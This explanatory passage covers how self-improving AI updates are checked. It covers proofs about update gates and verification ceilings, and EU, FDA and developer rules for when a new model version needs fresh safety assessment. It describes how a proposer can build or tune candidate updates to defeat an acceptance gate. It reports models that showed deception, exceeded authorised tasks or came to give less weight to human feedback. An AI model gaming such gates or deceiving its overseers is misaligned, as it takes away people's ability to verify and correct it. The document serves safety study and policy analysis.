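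Later work gets around the obstacle in limited settings. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) describes environments in which certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out, crediting Stuart Armstrong, that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. It also sketches proofs that some of these agents would have no reason to modify themselves. One proof assumes that the agent never gets stuck with choices that seem best individually but combine poorly. The paper calls this kind of self-trust "bold and unjustifiable" and looks for weaker assumptions.

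### Why can't an automatic gate always be right?

A gate that tests candidates doesn't have to prove anything about their reasoning, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't affect it directly. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that automatic gates have their own limit.

In this model, an agent is a program, and an update replaces it with a candidate program supplied by a proposer. The gate is also a program. It receives the code of the current agent and the candidate, and it must always stop with a decision. In the simplest version, an agent scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. An ideal gate would accept every candidate that scores higher than the current agent and reject the rest.

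To show that no such gate exists, Moser and colleagues start with an agent that scores 0 and build a candidate that contains a copy of the gate. The candidate runs the gate on its own code, which a standard theorem about programs makes possible, and then does the opposite of what the decision calls for:

- If the gate accepts the candidate, it outputs 0, so the gate has accepted something that isn't an improvement.
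- If the gate rejects the candidate, it outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

The acceptance test is wrong in both cases. The argument applies to any score that depends only on an agent's behaviour, as long as some possible agent scores higher than another.

The proposer can prevent the gate from picking an improvement from a list, even though this might seem easier for the gate than judging every candidate correctly. The proposer offers a list in which only one candidate could be an improvement, and that candidate fails if the gate chooses it and succeeds if the gate doesn't.

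Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their tools are old and that the result for single candidates is close to Rice's theorem of 1953. That theorem implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do.

### Randomising or hiding the gate

If a gate decides partly by chance, a candidate can't predict its decision with certainty. Suppose such a gate flips coins and is wrong about any candidate at most a third of the time. Another program could go through every possible sequence of flips, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept the candidate if that probability is at least half. This program would always be right without using chance. The proof above rules out such a program, so the random gate can't exist either.

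Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to build the candidate that defeats it, but that candidate still exists. A proposer can also learn to predict a hidden gate from its past decisions or from reviewers' comments. If the gate changes as it records earlier cases, some candidate still defeats it in each state.

### What does a time limit restore?

The proof sets no limit on how long programs can run. Real tests have time limits and a finite number of candidates. Moser and colleagues show that under these conditions, a gate can always be right about the score within the time limit. It runs each candidate until the candidate finishes or time runs out, then picks one that scores higher than the current agent, if there is one.

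The trick no longer works because the candidate doesn't have time to run the gate. The gate may spend the full time limit on each candidate it tests, so a candidate that runs a copy of the gate will exceed its own limit and score 0.

This guarantee covers only what the test measures. A correct answer that arrives one second after the time limit counts as a failure, even if the user would have waited for it.

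### A measured score that rises while the true score falls

Moser and colleagues use this gap to construct a series of updates that all pass the test but make the agent worse. Suppose a test has ten tasks, each with a ten-minute limit. The original agent solves every task but takes eleven minutes on each, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes the agent solve one slow task immediately but fail another.

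| Update | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With 2*k* tasks, each update raises the measured score by 1 and lowers the true score by 1. After *k* updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to *k*, while the true score has fallen from 2*k* to *k*.

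This example doesn't depend on noise, reused questions or gaming of the gate. A fixed reference wouldn't help, because the final version beats the original 5 to 0 under the same time limit. It would therefore pass a bridge test with that limit and be approved as the new reference state.

A longer limit reveals the loss. With twelve minutes per task, the original scores 10 and the first update 9. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest using a short limit for routine tests and occasionally repeating them with a longer one. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a similar series exists for any limit. They don't say how quickly drift could grow if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

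The example also assumes that a late answer is worth as much as a quick one. If users need an answer within ten minutes, the measured score is the right one and every update is an improvement. The team has to decide what counts as success before it can tell whether the agent has drifted.

### Why does verification get harder near the top?

Even when a test measures the right thing, a good agent leaves little room for improvement. Under the Two-Gate rule, a candidate's gain on failed tasks has to cover the allowed loss on successful ones plus measurement error, and Cai and colleagues show that this creates a performance ceiling. The rule can't reliably approve any further change unless the current agent's score is below

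1 − (1 − *Z*)δ − ε,

where *Z* is again the failure rate, δ the allowed change on successful tasks, and ε the total allowance for error. The table assumes pass-or-fail tasks, a δ of 0.05 and an ε of 0.03, and gives all figures as percentages of the tasks.

| Current success rate | Largest possible gain | Allowed loss plus error | Can a candidate pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 7.0 | Yes |
| 90% | 10 | 7.5 | Yes |
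| 93% | 7 | 7.65 | No |
| 96% | 4 | 7.8 | No |

In this example, the ceiling is about 92.4%. Above it, the rule would reject even a candidate that fixed every failure and broke nothing, because it counts the full allowed loss against the candidate.

Cai and colleagues raise the ceiling with another rule, which estimates how much each candidate actually lost on the successful tasks. The rule ignores any improvement on those tasks, whereas the Two-Gate rule counts changes in either direction. In simplified form, the guaranteed gain is

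gain on failed tasks − measured loss on successful tasks − allowance for error.

Suppose the current agent succeeds at 93% of tasks. A candidate gains 5 points by fixing failures and loses 0.5 points elsewhere. With the same 3-point allowance for error, the guaranteed gain is 1.5 points, so the candidate passes. The ceiling in this example rises to 97%, where the largest possible gain is 3 points, the same as the allowance.

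Higher scores require more precise measurement. Under the testing plan that Cai and colleagues analyse, halving the distance to a perfect score requires roughly four times as many tasks and four times as many runs of each, or about 16 times as many runs in total. They also prove that under any rule, the worst-case number of runs must grow at least in inverse proportion to that distance. This minimum is a poor guide to how many runs are needed in practice. For example, it is only two runs when 20% of outputs count as failures and the agent is 1 point from a perfect score.

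The ceiling limits only what a team can verify. An agent above it may still improve, but the team would have to accept more risk or gather better evidence.

### How many good changes does a strict gate reject?

A limit on the total number of harmful approvals can also stop progress. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies a gate that classifies changes to a model as safe or unsafe. Suppose the gate evaluates a million changes and may approve only one unsafe change in total, on average. If the scores of safe and unsafe changes form two bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart, the gate can approve at most about 87 safe changes.

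To stop all but one in a million unsafe changes, the gate's threshold must be about 4.75 standard deviations above their average score. Safe changes average only one standard deviation higher than unsafe ones, so about 87 in a million of them pass. With a better test that separated the averages by four standard deviations, about 226,000 in a million would pass. Lonkar's rule takes advantage of this by requiring more data for each new candidate.

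Scrivens's alternative is a gate that approves only changes proven to be safe. For example, if the current model has a known safety margin and there is a proven limit on how much a small change can affect its behaviour, any sufficiently small change is safe. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, such a gate approved 35% of safe changes. However, the limit used in that test was estimated, not proven, and Scrivens had a full proof only when far fewer of the model's parameters could change.

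### What can a practical gate still guarantee?

The impossibility proof shows that no gate can be right about every possible candidate, but it doesn't show that a gate will often be wrong about the candidates a team sees. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that Rice's theorem and the Löbian obstacle limit self-improvement without ruling it out.

A gate can still provide one of the two guarantees. If it accepts only updates that come with a valid proof of improvement, as a Gödel machine does, it never accepts a bad one, assuming the axioms are sound. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. That may be acceptable to a team that cares more about avoiding harm than about speed.

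Teams can also restrict the updates. For example, if an agent may only choose among twenty approved prompts, the team can test all twenty. Teams can also keep the proposer from learning anything about the gate's decisions, but then it can't learn from its rejected candidates. Moser and colleagues have not worked out which restrictions restore which guarantees.

The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because such a gate isn't purely a program. Human judgement might therefore help, but this doesn't show that people would make better decisions.

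Even a correct decision about today's performance may not lead to lasting improvement. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which an agent adopts a real improvement and then can no longer produce another that meets the target. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) warn that an agent that changes how it learns could give less and less weight to human feedback while still doing well on its tasks. Ordinary tests would miss this, so Wang and colleagues propose also measuring how much a set of corrections changes an agent's behaviour. A team could run that test on a copy of each candidate before adopting the candidate.

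## How do regulators and AI developers decide when a new version needs fresh assessment?

A full safety assessment can take weeks, and many developers update their systems more often than that. Regulators and companies therefore have rules for deciding which updates need one. These rules can be compared by which baseline they use, how much change they allow, and whether they count successive small changes together.

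| Rule | Comparator | What triggers a new assessment | Do small changes count together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, for the most advanced general-purpose models | The last report on the model's risks | A material change to the case for safety, or six months for leading models | In effect, yes |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The initial assessment | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the system's purpose | The definition doesn't settle this |
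| US rules for medical software, without a change plan | The last version the regulator cleared | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change of purpose | Yes |
| US rules for medical software, with a change plan | The limits in the plan | A significant change outside the plan | The plan has to cover their combined effect |
| Anthropic's 2024 safety policy | The last model to have a full assessment | A large increase in capability, or six months of improvements | Yes |

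### When does the EU's Code of Practice require a new assessment?

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The chapter covers "systemic" risks, such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control over a model.

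Before placing a model on the EU market, a signatory identifies these risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It then sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation.

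The developer must repeat the assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. Possible grounds include further training, access to new tools, a serious incident, or better tests that cast doubt on the old results. If the developer made the change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Developers of leading models must also update their reports at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed since its last report or a more capable one will follow within a month. They can reuse parts of the old assessment that are still valid.

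Because each new version is compared with the last report, small changes add up. Suppose a report argues that a model is safe because it fails at least 60% of attempts to plan a cyberattack. The model initially fails 90% of attempts, and each update lowers this rate by 4 percentage points. Each update looks minor compared with the previous version, but the eighth lowers the failure rate to 58%, which invalidates the argument.

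How well this works depends on the developer's judgement, because the Code doesn't set a numerical threshold for "materially". Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at points they choose, for example after a certain amount of time or training, and they have to justify the choice. They also set their own criteria for acceptable risk. If a developer loosened those criteria after every assessment, the standard could fall even though each model passed. The Code makes this easier to notice by requiring developers to give the AI Office a record of how and why their framework has changed.

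### Which models can serve as a "safe reference"?

The Code reduces a developer's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". For example, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators to test it. The developer compares the models separately for each systemic risk, so a model might qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

A safe reference model has to meet three conditions:

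- It has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report, or it was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. And the developer must not know of any other difference that could materially raise the risk. This is a non-inferiority test for safety, in which a higher capability score counts against the new model.

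Without the condition about a full assessment, small increases could build up from model to model. Suppose a reference model scores 40 on a cyberattack benchmark and the developer treats a difference of 1 point as negligible. A second model scores 41 and qualifies. A third scores 42, which is too high to qualify against the first model but would qualify if the second were the reference.

The Code appears to prevent this. It refers to the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment for a similarly safe model, which suggests that a model hasn't completed the assessment if its developer used these exemptions. The model could then become the incumbent but not the reference state. The Code doesn't state this outright, however, and a developer might argue that completing every part that applied to the model counts as completing the assessment.

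The exception for older models is a weaker point because it lets a model become a reference without a full assessment under the Code. The drafters' statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the market. These could be references if they meet the other two conditions. But the exception matters less as models improve, since a new model that is materially more capable in a relevant area can't use these older models as references to avoid a full assessment.

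If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The developer must keep documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market, but the Code has no equivalent rule for keeping the model itself in working order. If the old model no longer runs, nobody can test it on newer benchmarks.

### What is a substantial modification?

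The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against legal requirements, including those for accuracy, human oversight and risk management.

Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification is a later change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The EU kept this definition when it amended the Act in July 2026, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. After a substantial modification, the system needs a new conformity assessment, even if only its current user will keep using it. This requirement doesn't apply yet because the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems until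 late 2027 or 2028.

For systems that keep learning after release, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a copy of the relevant provision. The provider therefore has a reason to plan for as many changes as possible. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice, because it determines how much reassessment is needed later and who must do it.

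It's also unclear how certain an effect on compliance has to be. The definition covers a change that affects compliance, but the European Commission's *Recital 128* refers to one that "may affect" it. The recital gives a new operating system as an example. Under the broader wording, many routine updates could require a new assessment.

Schnurr illustrates the difficulty with a retailer that uses AI to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also starts using it to choose employees for promotion, adds their performance reviews and has it analyse video recordings, the change is probably substantial. Other cases are harder to judge:

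- The retailer uses the same system for all its vacancies.
- It regularly retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly change how well the system works for different groups of people.
- It lowers the score that an applicant needs to reach the shortlist.
- The supplier replaces the underlying language model with a newer version.

Regular retraining could cause cumulative drift. If each round makes the system slightly less accurate for older applicants, each change may seem too small to count as substantial. The initial assessment should help because it is a fixed reference, but the definition refers to "a change" and doesn't specify whether several changes should be counted together.

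A new assessment wouldn't necessarily reveal the decline either. It checks whether the system meets the requirements, not whether it is as good as the previous version. A system that was once far better than the law requires could lose most of that advantage and still pass.

### When a planned update disrupts another system

The rules are harder to apply to a pipeline, because each assessment covers a single system. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different suppliers. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A later system uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm if the patient's condition worsens on the ward.

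The supplier of the first system then retrains it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The supplier had planned the update, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But "high risk" now describes a somewhat different group of patients, and the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Schnurr notes that the risk of the whole chain can change without a substantial modification to any one system, and it isn't clear which supplier would be responsible.

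A hospital could reduce this problem by testing the whole chain against a fixed reference whenever one part changes. The hospital would need suppliers to announce their updates, but Schnurr finds that the Act gives little guidance on how companies should notify each other of changes.

### How do the FDA's change control plans work?

In the United States, medical device makers can get approval in advance for changes to their devices. This was still a proposal in 2019, when Feng and colleagues simulated update policies. Congress made it law in December 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

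A predetermined change control plan has three parts. The first describes the planned changes, and the second sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks. It compares the device after each change with the unchanged device, and must also cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

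For example, a company might plan to retrain software that detects tumours so that it works with images from new scanners. The plan would state which data the company will use and how accurate the new version must be. If an update meets these requirements, the company can release it without another submission. An update outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules, which require a new submission if the update could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or makes a major change to the intended use.

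The ordinary rules also cover small changes. The FDA's 2017 guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device* tells companies to compare each new version with the last one the FDA cleared and to consider all the changes since then together. In the first section's worked example, the company would consider the full 8-point loss at the tenth revision.

510(k) is the usual route to market for moderate-risk devices. A company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. Under the 2022 law, only the version that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes made under a plan can serve as a predicate. Doctors may therefore use the updated version while the older one remains the reference for new devices. Lonkar recommends the same separation for AI agents.

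However, this protection lasts only until the next clearance. A newly cleared device can become a predicate, so a series of clearances can still move the reference and allow bio-creep.

### What triggers a new assessment at AI developers?

AI developers have their own policies for dangerous capabilities. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, all the policies it studied set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon, and committed the developer to testing whether its models were approaching them. Because a threshold is fixed, a series of small improvements can't shift it, but the developer has to test often enough to notice when a model gets close.

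Early policies set numerical thresholds for reassessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last model to be fully assessed. It defined this as at least four times the effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, or six months of accumulated improvements. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. Both companies have since revised these policies.

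Measuring from the last assessment instead of the last release lets small increases add up. Suppose each new model has 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before. The third new model would have about 4.1 times as much as the original, enough to trigger a full assessment under Anthropic's 2024 rule. If the company compared each model only with its predecessor, the increase would always be 1.6 times and this trigger would never apply. The six-month limit covered improvements that the company couldn't easily express as effective compute.

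OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 relied more on judgement. It covered every advanced model the company planned to release, but it covered incremental updates only if they brought an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. Discovering such an increase requires some kind of test, so this rule works only if even minor updates get a basic check.

OpenAI (2026) published another document in May to show how its practices meet the EU Code and a California law, and described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. By August, however, the company considered the original framework, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

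### Reviews before staff use and before release

OpenAI now also reviews a model before giving more people access to it. Under *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it conducts one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before its release. The company also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use.

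An incident at OpenAI shows why a single review isn't enough. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests. If it had released the model publicly right after the original tests, users would probably have encountered these failures first.

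Reviews can also stop a release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported problems with deception and staying within authorised tasks. The number 6.1 suggests a modest update, so a policy that reviewed such updates only lightly might have missed these problems.

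OpenAI's board also has a role. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit. These cases show that reviews at OpenAI can have consequences, but not how many faulty models they let through.

### Should small updates get a lighter review?

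The main argument for light review is that full assessments take time. The Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. A company that updates its model every week would release about four more versions before it finished evaluating the first.

If a company has to repeat a full assessment before it can correct a safety fault, users also keep the faulty version for longer. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, strict policies delayed good updates when most candidate updates were improvements. Schnurr warns that companies may stop improving their systems if too many changes count as substantial, and recommends that routine updates normally be exempt. Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from such an exemption, are members of the organisation that published Schnurr's paper, though the paper presents its views as Schnurr's own.

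The case against light review is that a small change can have a large effect. For instance, Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests once its prompt included its own saved notes. A rule based on the amount of new training would not have detected this change.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose AI model may take on the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* points out that some modifications change a model's behaviour and risks without needing much computing power. The guidelines treat the threshold only as an indication, so it doesn't have to decide every case.

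Light review also lets small losses build up. Schnurr therefore suggests that the AI Office could require a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial modification. Companies could continue everyday development between checks but would have more compliance work.

A periodic check limits how long drift can continue unnoticed, but not how large it can become. A system updated weekly could lose 13 points in six months if a light review allows each update to lose up to 0.5 points. A 2-point limit on the total change since the last full assessment would trigger a new one in the fifth week. Anthropic's 2024 policy combined a periodic check with a limit on total change, though it measured increases in capability rather than losses.

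The right limit also depends on what the system can do. Burugupalli and colleagues propose setting the triggers for revalidation according to an agent's autonomy, how easily people can reverse its actions, how well they can trace its work, and the possible harm to patients. They recommend judging autonomy by everything the agent could do with its tools and passwords if a safeguard failed, not just by its assigned task. An agent that drafts summaries but could also alter patient records would need stricter triggers than its assigned task suggests.

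A review of existing rules and standards, including the AI Act and FDA guidance, found no minimum requirements for controlling changes to how an agent's steps and tools fit together. A team that reorders the steps in a pipeline or gives an agent a new tool may therefore have to decide for itself whether the new version needs a full assessment.
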